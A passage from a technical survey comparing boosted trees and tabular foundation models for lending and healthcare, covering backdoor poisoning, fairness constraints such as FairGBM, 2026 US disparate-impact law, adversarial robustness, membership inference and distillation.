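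A bank could remove the stored sums before sharing a model. But the default version of TreeSHAP relies on them, so the recipient would have to explain the model's decisions with the slower version that uses reference rows. The leaf values and thresholds would still reveal something about the training data.

### Hidden triggers in training data

Someone who can add or alter training rows may be able to plant a hidden trigger, which is a pattern that changes the model's behavior when it appears in an input. The model behaves normally on inputs without the pattern.

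*Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) showed that backdoor attacks can work on medical data. The researchers could fully control the predictions of recent models on tasks such as predicting a patient's death, using triggers that were hard to detect both in the training data and in use. The result doesn't establish whether boosted trees are more or less vulnerable than neural networks.

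*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) compared the effects of backdoor attacks on a LightGBM model and a neural network that identify malicious software. The network was generally more resistant. With only 0.25 per cent of the training data corrupted, the strongest attack on LightGBM made its accuracy on malicious files containing the trigger worse than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary harmless files hardly changed, so a validator who tested only on ordinary data would be unlikely to notice the attack.

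For a lender with a million loans, 0.25 per cent is 2,500 accounts, which would be expensive for an outsider to fake. For a hospital model trained on 40,000 patients, it is only 100 records, which one employee or a compromised data feed could alter. Security companies are more exposed than lenders or hospitals because they often train on files that strangers submit.

Several defences for neural networks look for corrupted rows in the hidden representation, where rows with the same trigger may form a separate group. To use these defences with a boosted model, a developer has to search for such groups in the original columns, for example in the few that most affect its predictions. The malware researchers tried these adapted defences and found the attacks difficult to stop completely, especially when the corrupted rows resembled ordinary ones.

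Investigators who can identify the corrupted rows can remove them and retrain, or use one of the faster deletion methods, but identifying the rows is harder. The checks for wrong labels in Brophy and colleagues' study work because a mislabelled row conflicts with similar rows, so they can miss a planted row that has a correct label and a low loss. Banks and hospitals therefore also need to control who can change training data, and to record where each row came from so that they can remove everything from a compromised source.

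## Enforcing fairness during training

Many methods for making neural networks fairer between groups also work on boosted trees with little change. They require only the derivative of a penalty with respect to the model's score, and boosting already uses derivatives of this kind to grow its trees.

Leaving race or sex out of the training data is not enough to make a model fair, because other columns can carry the same information. In *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) simulated a car insurer whose claims did not depend on the driver's sex. Car colour was related to both sex and aggressive driving. An ordinary boosted model used colour as a proxy for aggressive driving, and so predicted claims about one and a half times as often for men as for women.

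### Unequal false positives

Suppose a lender declines anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 30 per cent. A false positive is a declined applicant who would have repaid. The table shows 1,000 invented applicants from each of two groups.

| Predicted risk | Group A: repay / default | Group B: repay / default |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 855 / 60 | 680 / 96 |
| 30–40% | 28 / 15 | 80 / 44 |
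| Over 40% | 17 / 25 | 40 / 60 |

The false-positive rate is 5 per cent in group A (45 of 900) and 15 per cent in group B (120 of 800). Yet the predictions are about equally accurate for both groups. In the middle band, for example, 35 per cent of borrowers from each group default. The false-positive rates differ because more people in group B default, so more of its reliable borrowers resemble defaulters.

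The lender could change the threshold.

| Threshold | False positives, A | False positives, B | Defaults caught (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 5.0% | 15.0% | 144 |
| 30% for A, 40% for B | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100 |
| 40% for everyone | 1.9% | 5.0% | 85 |

Separate thresholds for each group close the gap, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and US law forbids lenders to apply different standards by race or sex. A higher threshold for everyone avoids that problem but catches fewer defaults and leaves part of the gap.

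The lender could also reweight the training rows, for example by counting each group B applicant who repaid as 1.5 rows. If the model keeps the same three bands, the predicted risk in the middle band falls from 35 to 29 per cent. The lender then approves everyone in that band, just as if it had raised the threshold to 40 per cent for everyone. The true risk is still 35 per cent, so the model is no longer calibrated. Retraining may do better than raising the threshold, because the extra weight can lead the trees to split on columns that identify reliable borrowers in group B, such as rent payments.

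### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the main model's prediction. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained the main model to predict the outcome while increasing the adversary's error. If the adversary receives only the prediction, this pushes the model towards demographic parity, where each group gets positive predictions at the same rate. Giving the adversary the true outcome as well changes the target to equalised odds, where the groups have the same error rates.

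Zhang and colleagues tested equalised odds on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share of high earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. Much of the gain in equality came from more errors on the group that had done better on each measure. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the training is "often touchy" and can quickly diverge with the wrong settings.

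In a neural network, the adversary's gradient reaches the score first and then passes back through the layers to the weights. A boosted model needs only the first step. Grari and colleagues fit each new tree to

−∂L/∂F + λ ∂L_A/∂F,

where F is the row's score, L is the ordinary loss, L_A is the adversary's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The adversary then trains on the updated scores. It has to be a network or another smooth model, because ordinary trees would return no gradient. Because boosting never revises its earlier trees, Grari and colleagues trained the adversary several times for every tree, to catch bias early.

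The table compares accuracy before and after adding a requirement that the group with fewer positive predictions receive them at about 90 per cent of the other group's rate. The last column shows results for the better of two adversarial networks.

| Prediction (groups) | Trees, ordinary | Trees, fair | Network, ordinary | Network, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 86.8% | 84.9% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
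| Reoffending (race) | 69.1% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Credit-card default (sex) | 82.9% | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| Buying a bank deposit (age) | 90.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.2% |

The fair trees matched or beat the fair networks on all four datasets, but mainly because trees were more accurate to begin with. On three of the four, the fairness requirement reduced the trees' accuracy more than the networks'.

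### FairGBM

A limit on false-positive rates is harder to add to boosting, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the number of false positives unchanged. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, replace that count with a smooth substitute. Each person with a negative outcome, such as a borrower who repays, contributes

ln(1 + e^F),

which rises steadily with the score. FairGBM then alternates between two steps. It adds a tree that reduces the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the smooth gap between groups. Then it measures the real gap, raising the penalty if the gap is above the limit and lowering it otherwise.

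For someone who repays, ln(1 + e^F) is also the ordinary logistic loss. FairGBM's penalty therefore in effect gives more weight to reliable borrowers in the group with more false positives, as in the lender's example, but FairGBM adjusts the weight after every tree. The penalty also gives less weight to reliable borrowers in the other group, so part of the improvement may come from declining more of them.

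Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on five census datasets, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows, and on more than 500,000 online applications to a large European bank, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent. On the census data, they tried to equalise the share of positive cases missed among men and women. On the bank data, they tried to equalise the share of honest applicants wrongly blocked among those under 50 and those aged 50 or over, while keeping the overall share to no more than 5 per cent. The bank's test data came from the latest month of applications.

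The table covers the income dataset and the bank data. Fairness is 100 per cent when the two groups have equal error rates. The hours are the time taken to train 100 models with each method. From these, the researchers chose the models with the best mix of performance and fairness.

| Method | Income: fairness / accuracy | Hours | Fraud: fairness / fraud caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 74.6% / 81.1% | 4.6 | 66.6% / 61.1% | 1.4 |
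| FairGBM | 99.3% / 81.7% | 9.9 | 87.5% / 65.9% | 3.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 93.8% / 81.6% | 99.4 | not tested | – |
| Grid search over penalties | 65.8% / 81.8% | 43.8 | 98.4% / 23.7% | 21.4 |
| Random search over weights | 41.5% / 77.5% | 37.1 | 84.6% / 37.4% | 10.3 |

The last three methods also use LightGBM but treat it as a black box and train it repeatedly with different weights. Exponentiated gradient, the strongest of them on the census data, outputs only yes or no, so the bank could not have adjusted its threshold to meet the 5 per cent limit. FairGBM was best on one of the other four census datasets and tied with other methods on the remaining three.

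The ordinary LightGBM models in the table gave up some performance for fairness. When the researchers put nearly all the weight on catching fraud, LightGBM caught 67.3 per cent of it with 36.0 per cent fairness, and FairGBM caught 66.6 per cent with 80.2 per cent fairness. The difference in fraud caught was not statistically significant. FairGBM's results are good for about twice the training time, but they come from its developers, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai.

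FairGBM's mathematical guarantee covers a version that uses a randomly chosen number of trees for each case, which a lender would struggle to justify to applicants. The ordinary version performed similarly in tests. FairGBM also enforces its fairness constraints at a predicted probability of 0.5, and the groups' error rates may differ again at other thresholds. A developer who wants to use a different threshold has to add it to the training as another constraint.

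Cruz and colleagues did not test adversarial boosting, and Grari and colleagues gave no training times, so it is unclear whether FairGBM or adversarial boosting is better. FairGBM is simpler to run because it doesn't need a separate neural network. An adversary is trained to detect differences across the whole range of scores, which may suit a lender that uses several thresholds.

### A method that needs the input gradient

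Methods for individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike, are harder to apply to trees than adversarial debiasing is. The neural version alters a person's record to find a similar one that the network treats differently. This search relies on the model's output changing smoothly with its inputs. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (Vargo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead searches only among the training rows. This works with trees, but it can miss unfair treatment of people unlike anyone in the training data.

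### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also reduce unfairness without a special training method. It can train several hundred models with different columns, settings and row weights, then choose one of the most accurate that also has a small gap between groups. Such a search might find models like the two in the fraud results above, which catch about the same amount of fraud but treat older and younger applicants very differently.

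This search matters legally because of disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group more than others. Even a policy that serves a real business need can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases, because many different models can be about equally accurate. They think the law should require companies to make reasonable efforts to find one, since companies have had little incentive to look and the people they reject are poorly placed to search for one themselves.

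Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) accept in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that companies can search for less discriminatory models, but argue that no purely numerical definition of such a model will work. Someone has to judge, for example, how much accuracy a lender can reasonably be asked to give up.

Chance can also make a search look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 models all have actual false-positive rates of 5 and 10 per cent in two groups, and the lender measures them on 1,000 reliable borrowers from each. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about two percentage points instead of five. Testing the models on the same people makes their measurement errors similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but the lender should still check its choice on fresh data.

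Many in the industry object to the legal doctrine itself. The Mortgage Bankers Association, for example, argues that a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Supporters of a search can reply that the finished model need not use race, but comparing the models does require data on race, or estimates of it.

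### US law in 2026

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact in lending. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The agency had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also ended its disparate-impact enforcement, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

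The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its rule and said that most opposed it, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Lawyers who welcomed the change argued in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) that the old approach had often gone beyond the language of the Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association challenged the rule in federal court, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The courts may reject the agency's reading of the Act.

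Disparate impact still matters to lenders under the rule. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised them in April to keep testing for it, because liability remained under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. New Jersey has such a law in the form of a rule, which the mortgage bankers have asked a federal court to strike down. Intentional discrimination is still illegal everywhere, and lenders must still give declined applicants specific reasons.

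### Predicting the wrong thing

A fairness penalty cannot correct a model that predicts the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted patients' future costs. It did not use race as an input.

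Black and White patients with the same risk score had roughly equal costs afterward, so the model passed a common fairness test. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. A more accurate model, whether trees or a network, would have predicted the same unequal spending more precisely.

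Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way but on different labels, which are the outcomes a model learns to predict. The table covers the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of patients who were Black | Share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

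The manufacturer confirmed the problem on data from more than 3.5 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining costs with chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to the University of Chicago's business school. The school's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) describes models trained on the wrong target as "far more common" than models that fail because their training data left out some groups.

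The choice of fairness measure can also affect accuracy more than the choice of model. On the reoffending data, Grari and colleagues' fair trees were 64.5 per cent accurate under demographic parity and 66.2 per cent under equalised odds, a difference of 1.7 points. Under demographic parity, the trees beat the best adversarial network by 0.4 points. But on the income data, the two differences were about equal.

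Lenders face similar choices when they define default. If a lender counts anyone 60 days late as having defaulted, its model may penalise people with irregular incomes who pay late but repay in full. Equalising false-positive rates would not fix this, because the lender's data would record those borrowers as defaulters.

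## Neural models that could replace or be combined with trees

Most of the safety methods that fail on boosted trees need input gradients, parameter gradients or hidden representations. Pretrained networks for tabular data have all three, so a bank or hospital that switched to one could use more of these methods. These networks also now lead the main accuracy benchmarks. But in direct tests, attackers fooled early pretrained networks about as easily as XGBoost, and these networks can also reveal whose records they use to make predictions.

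### How a tabular foundation model works

Kong and colleagues pretrain TabFM on synthetic tables. They generate each table from a random causal graph, in which some columns are noisy functions of others, and vary the number of columns, the share of missing values and the balance of outcomes. They hide the outcomes of some rows, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the table. Training on a huge number of these tables teaches the network a general way of predicting from labelled rows.

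The best possible prediction in this exercise is an average over every process that could have generated the table, weighted by how well each fits the labelled rows:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D),

where D is the set of labelled rows, x is the new row, y is its outcome and the sum runs over the possible processes φ. Suppose that there are only two processes, equally common in pretraining, and the labelled rows are the six loans from the first section.

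| Process | Chance of the six observed outcomes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk is 10% below a debt ratio of 0.35 and 60% above it | 0.105 | 83% |
| Default risk is 33% for everyone | 0.022 | 17% |

For a new applicant with a debt ratio of 0.50, the best prediction is 0.83 × 0.60 + 0.17 × 0.33 = 0.55. At a debt ratio of 0.20, it is 0.14. Training pushes a real network's output towards the same answer, although the network does not list processes or compute weights like these. *Seldon TFM family* points out that this training works on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles the invented ones.

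To use the trained network, a lender supplies its past loans with their outcomes (the context) along with the new applications. The network's parameters stay fixed. It combines information across rows through attention, which weights each labelled row by its relevance to the row being predicted.

The main designs differ in where they apply attention. TabPFN's second version compares rows separately within every column, so 10,000 rows and 100 columns require about 10 billion comparisons per layer. TabICL first compresses each row into a single list of numbers, which cuts the comparisons between rows to about 100 million per layer. TabFM alternates several times between attention within columns and attention within rows before it compresses the rows. It scores each new application using the labelled rows but not the other new applications, so an applicant's score does not depend on who else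 applied that day.

### What the hidden representations contain

Researchers can now study how these networks reach their predictions. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabPFN's second version works much like a weighted vote. At a late layer, its attention concentrates on a few labelled rows, and a vote using those rows' labels closely matches the network's predicted probabilities (average correlation 0.89). When the researchers made that layer weight all rows equally, accuracy fell from 87 to 49 per cent, no better than always predicting the most common outcome.

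TabICL's second version is about as accurate but behaves as if it averaged the representations of each class and assigned a new row to the nearest average. Applying either model's rule to the other's representations lowered accuracy by 33 to 40 percentage points, so an explanation that a validator has checked on one network may be wrong for another.

A lender using TabPFN could use the vote to list the past applicants who most affected a decision. But the vote is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the number of classes rises. It also doesn't show which of the applicant's own values counted against them, which an adverse action notice requires.

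Distances in a neural network's hidden representation are not always useful. When Biloš and colleagues classified rows by their five nearest neighbours in the final representation, accuracy was 85.6 per cent for TabICL but only 54.7 per cent for TabPFN. A hospital that wanted to flag unfamiliar patients by their distance from familiar ones would therefore need to test the method on the specific model it uses.

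Column order can matter too. Shuffling the columns changed accuracy by up to eight percentage points, but removing certain position signals from TabPFN and TabICL made them insensitive to some kinds of reordering without reducing accuracy. In boosted trees, column order normally matters only when splits are equally good or when training samples columns at random.

Some pretrained networks also give more detailed estimates of uncertainty than standard boosted trees. Seldon's regression model outputs 999 quantiles, so a lender gets a distribution for the amount it will recover from a bad loan. TabPFN-3.5's prediction intervals were more reliable than XGBoost's in the tests described earlier.

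### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a network predicts a 20 per cent risk of default for an applicant when the table has no column for missed payments. It separately predicts a 30 per cent chance that the applicant has missed a payment. With the column included, it predicts a default risk of 40 per cent if the applicant has missed a payment and 15 per cent if not. These last three figures imply an overall risk of 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 22.5 per cent, which contradicts the original prediction of 20 per cent.

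*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained networks for contradictions like this and found them in every network on every dataset. TabFM was the most consistent classifier overall, but on one credit dataset its two answers still differed by about 0.025 on average and by 0.19 for the worst row. More accurate networks were not reliably more consistent, so accuracy leaderboards don't reveal the problem.

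The contradictions matter when an entry is blank. The lender can drop the column for everyone or average the predictions over the entry's likely values, and the two methods can give different scores. Boosted trees don't guarantee consistency either, because the lender would train separate models with and without the column. Klötergens and colleagues tested only pretrained networks, so it is unclear whether trees are more or less consistent.

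### Attacks on pretrained networks and XGBoost

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares several kinds of model under the same attack. The attack first follows the input gradient, then runs an evolutionary search that needs only the model's outputs. Only the search applies to tree models. The altered rows had to satisfy known relationships between columns, but the allowed changes were large. The table gives the percentage of positive cases each model identified before and after the attack.

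| Model | Credit applications | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| TabPFN, second version | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |
| STG, an ordinary network | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |

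The pretrained networks did slightly better than XGBoost under attack on phishing addresses and slightly worse on the other two datasets. STG, an ordinary network that learns which columns to ignore, clearly did best. Some networks may therefore help, but the pretrained ones did not overall. These 2025 results are for early versions, and the pretrained networks used at most 10,000 labelled rows.

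A gradient-based test can overstate a model's robustness even when the model has gradients. On phishing addresses, TabICL still identified 82.9 per cent of positive cases after a gradient attack alone, but only 20.2 per cent after a search-based attack was added. A bank that switches from trees to a neural network still needs the search-based tests it would use on trees.

Pretrained networks can also help people attack trees. An attacker with some similar data can use one, without training it, as a stand-in for a lender's secret model and look for input changes that fool the stand-in. On the credit data, changes designed to fool TabPFN cut XGBoost's figure from 67.9 to 32.7 per cent.

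The main defence in the study replaces labelled rows with altered copies that keep their correct outcomes, without changing the network's weights. On the credit data, this raised TabPFN's score under attack from about 10 to 41 per cent. STG reached 81.5 per cent with ordinary adversarial training.

Neural models are harder to verify than trees because methods that combine a tree model's boxes don't apply to them. A proof about a pretrained network would also hold only for one set of labelled rows, since changing those rows changes the predictions.

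Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, study applicants who adjust their records to suit the model. In their model, an applicant with record x submits the record x′ that maximises

f(x′) − λc(x, x′),

where f is the score the applicant wants to raise, c is the cost of the change and λ sets how much cost matters. TabPFN's accuracy fell as more applicants did this. The proposed remedy simulates the changes and adds the resulting records to the context, which takes far less time than retraining and can be repeated whenever applicants change their behaviour. It assumes that the changes never affect the true outcome, so it would treat someone who actually paid off a debt like someone who hid one.

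Tampering with the labelled rows is another risk. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the rows that were closest, on average, to all the others, which lowered the networks' accuracy by about three to four percentage points. A corrupted row added to a network's context affects the next prediction, whereas one added to a boosted model's training data has no effect until the bank retrains the model, which gives validators a chance to catch it.

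### Private records in the context

A pretrained network needs the labelled rows, or representations computed from them, for every prediction. A hospital that wants a partner to use such a model therefore has to share patient data or make the predictions itself. A boosted model can run without its training data, although the stored trees may reveal some of that data.

An attacker who sees only the network's predictions can also learn whose records are in the context. If the attacker queries the network with a row that is already in the context, the network can match it through attention and predict its outcome with near certainty. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attackers could exploit this on five datasets with TabPFN.

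| What the attacker can do | AUC | Share of context rows identified, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| See decisions | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| See probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| See decisions and add rows to the context | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| See probabilities and add rows to the context | 0.96 | 75.4% |

An applicant who sees only a lender's decision would do little better than guessing whether a particular record was in the model's context, but a business partner who receives probabilities could do much better. Averages also understate the risk to the most exposed people. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on clinical records about pregnancy, it was possible to tell almost every time whether the most exposed record was in the context of recent versions of TabPFN and TabICL.

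In the deletion tests described earlier, a membership attack on boosted trees with default settings was about as accurate as guessing. That attack was different and probably weaker, so the results do not prove that trees are safer. They are still a reason to test a network before sharing its probabilities.

Both groups propose defences based on differential privacy. Wahdany and colleagues split the private rows among several copies of the network, which vote on the outcomes of made-up rows. Random noise protects the vote, and the made-up rows then replace the private ones as the context. Average accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, fell from 76.7 to 71.2 per cent with ε = 10, which is weak protection, and to 55.6 per cent with ε = 1, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

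PrivTab, a network built by Alrawajfeh and colleagues, converts the private rows into a noisy summary and makes all later predictions from that summary, so the rows no longer have to be available. Its pretraining included the noise, so the network learned to allow for it. On 33 datasets with moderate to strong privacy, PrivTab beat private logistic regression and a private ordinary network. It took about 10 milliseconds to prepare for a new dataset, while the others took minutes. The comparison did not include private boosted trees, so a bank that uses trees would have to run that test itself.

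Deleting a person's data is easier than with trees if the lender uses the network without fine-tuning it. The lender removes the person's row from the context and from any stored representations, and the next prediction is the same as if the row had never been there. If the lender has fine-tuned the network on its own loans, the weights also depend on that row, and removing its influence raises the same problems as in any other neural network.

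### Costs of relying on someone else's network

TreeSHAP works only on trees, so a lender that switches to a neural model has to estimate Shapley values by sampling. If it samples 2,000 sets of columns and fills in the unknown values from 100 reference applicants, explaining one decision takes 200,000 predictions. According to *Seldon TFM family*, the ten best models on TabArena take from under 0.1 to over 8 seconds per 1,000 predictions, so one explanation would take from under 20 seconds to about half an hour. The lender could instead drop the unknown columns from the table and predict again, but this may give different reasons because of the contradictions described above.

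Fairness penalties, such as the one in FairGBM, are applied during training. A network used as supplied is not trained on the lender's data, so a penalty cannot affect it. The lender would have to fine-tune the network, change the labelled rows or adjust the decision threshold.

Licences can rule out a model. Neuralk-AI allows companies to use its smallest model, Seldon-Mini, for internal business, but licenses the larger Seldon only for non-commercial research and evaluation. Seldon+ runs only on Neuralk-AI's servers, so a hospital using it would have to send patient records to an outside firm.

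The bank also depends on pretraining that it did not control. TabFM and the two downloadable Seldon models were pretrained only on synthetic tables, so their weights contain no real person's records until someone fine-tunes them on real data. Other developers also pretrain on real tables. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether an auditor can tell which tables a network was pretrained on. The test reached an AUC of 0.99 for SAP-RPT-1-OSS but detected nothing for Real-TabPFN-2.5. A bank whose vendor wants to pretrain on its clients' tables should ask for a test like this before agreeing.

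### Distilling a network into boosted trees

A bank can also use a pretrained network only during development. In distillation, a large model (the teacher) predicts probabilities for the training rows, and a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce them. A repaid loan appears in the data as a 0, whereas a teacher's estimate of 0.35 indicates that the loan was risky.

The teacher must not have a row's outcome in its context when it scores that row. Otherwise it can return the outcome with over 99.9 per cent confidence, which adds no information to the recorded outcome for the student to learn from. The same behaviour exposes people to membership attacks. In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) keep each row's outcome out of the context by dividing the rows into five parts and scoring each part with only the other four as context.

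The tests covered 153 datasets. Prediction times are for a GPU for the teacher and a single CPU core for the other models.

| Model | Average AUC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, second version (teacher) | 0.908 | 151 ms |
| XGBoost taught by TabICL | 0.882 | 1.9 ms |
| CatBoost, ordinary training | 0.876 | 1.2 ms |
| XGBoost, ordinary training | 0.872 | not given |

The distilled model is fast enough to check card payments, but its AUC is only 0.010 higher than that of ordinary XGBoost, less than a third of the teacher's lead. Tanna and colleagues report that it keeps 96.5 per cent of the best teacher's AUC, but ordinary XGBoost keeps about 95 per cent. They did not tune the ordinary tree models for each dataset, so tuning might achieve as much as distillation did. Most of the gain came on tables with 21 columns or fewer. On a dataset with 1,558 columns, the distilled model did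 clearly worse than CatBoost.

A lender can't easily predict which approach will suit its data, so it has to test both on its own loans. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, looked for properties of the 51 TabArena datasets that predict whether a pretrained network will beat other models. Nothing they tried did meaningfully better than always picking the more frequent winner.

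The distilled model, or student, is an ordinary boosted model, so TreeSHAP, tree verification and monotonic constraints all work on it. But a safety test of the teacher does not cover the student, even when their predictions are close. Suppose the teacher's predicted risk rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.50 as the debt ratio goes from 0.30 to 0.40, and the lender declines anyone above 0.46. The student approximates this with one step at 0.35, from 0.425 to 0.475, so its prediction is never more than 0.025 away from the teacher's. Yet applicants with debt ratios between 0.35 and 0.36 would be declined under the student and not under the teacher.

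| Debt ratio | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.345 | 0.445 (approve) | 0.425 (approve) |
| 0.355 | 0.455 (approve) | 0.475 (decline) |

A change of 0.01 flips the student's decision but not the teacher's. The lender therefore has to repeat its robustness tests on the student, and the reasons it gives applicants must explain the student's decisions. Calibration carried over fairly well in the study. On average, the tree students' calibration error stayed within about 0.01 of the teacher's.

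Distillation also complicates deletion. Each loan is in the teacher's context for four of the five parts, so it can affect the probabilities for about 80 per cent of the training rows. To delete a loan exactly, the lender must rerun the teacher as well as retrain the trees.

### Trees trained by gradient descent

GRANDE, which Marton and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps hard yes-or-no tests but trains all the trees together by gradient descent. When it makes a prediction, each test sends the row left or right as usual. When it computes gradients, training pretends that each test was a smooth curve,

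S(z) = ½(z/(1 + |z|) + 1),

where z is the distance between the row's value and the threshold. The curve is steepest near the threshold but never completely flat, so even rows far from it can still help to move it. The gradients do not exactly match the function that makes the predictions, but they work well enough for training.

GRANDE beat tuned XGBoost on 14 of 19 datasets. It ranked first of four methods on the five smallest datasets, but last on a large census dataset. These results predate the current pretrained networks. According to Marton, gradient training also makes it easier to combine trees with other kinds of data, so a hospital could train one model on both patient records and images.

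GRANDE provides parameter gradients, so developers can use training penalties that depend on more than the model's score. Its gradient with respect to the input is still zero almost everywhere, as in ordinary trees.

It can also lose some of the tools made for ordinary trees. GRANDE gives every leaf a weight as well as a value, and the weights of the leaves that a row reaches determine how much each tree counts. Suppose a row reaches a leaf with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2 in one tree, and a leaf with a value of 0.3 and a weight of 0 in another. The first tree counts for 88 per cent and the output is 0.83. If the row reached a different leaf in the second tree, with the same value but a weight of 2, the trees would count equally and the output would be 0.60. The first tree's contribution depends on which leaf the row reaches in the second, so TreeSHAP and the verification methods that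 add up separate trees do not apply without changes.

### Feeding a transformer's output to trees

Banks hold long lists of transactions that don't fit into one row per customer, so developers usually summarise them by hand in columns such as average monthly spending. A transformer can instead learn to turn the whole list into, say, 64 numbers, which boosted trees can use as extra columns. In 2025, researchers at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, described nuFormer, a transformer that turns transaction histories into such numbers and combines them with the bank's existing columns. They reported better results on recommendation problems. This is weaker evidence for credit decisions, where the bank has to explain refusals.

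Safety tools made for trees still work on the trees in a hybrid, but they cover only that last step. TreeSHAP might show that the 17th of the transformer's 64 numbers raised an applicant's risk, but a lender could not give that as a reason in a notice. Adding up the contributions of all 64 would give "transaction history", which is probably too vague. To give a specific reason, the lender would have to use neural-network methods to trace the result back through the transformer to particular transactions.

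Verification has the same problem. A proof that no small change in the 64 numbers can flip a decision doesn't show how much one extra payment would change those numbers. A monotonic constraint on the 17th number would mean little, since nobody knows what that number measures. If the bank had trained the transformer on a customer's transactions, retraining the trees without that customer's record would also leave the influence of those transactions in the transformer's weights.

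Published research is weak evidence that banks rely on these models. Biloš and colleagues work at Morgan Stanley and the nuFormer researchers work at Nubank, so large financial firms are studying them, but a paper by a bank's researchers doesn't show that the bank uses the model to decide on loans. A hospital or lender considering one of these models should ask the developer for results from live use.
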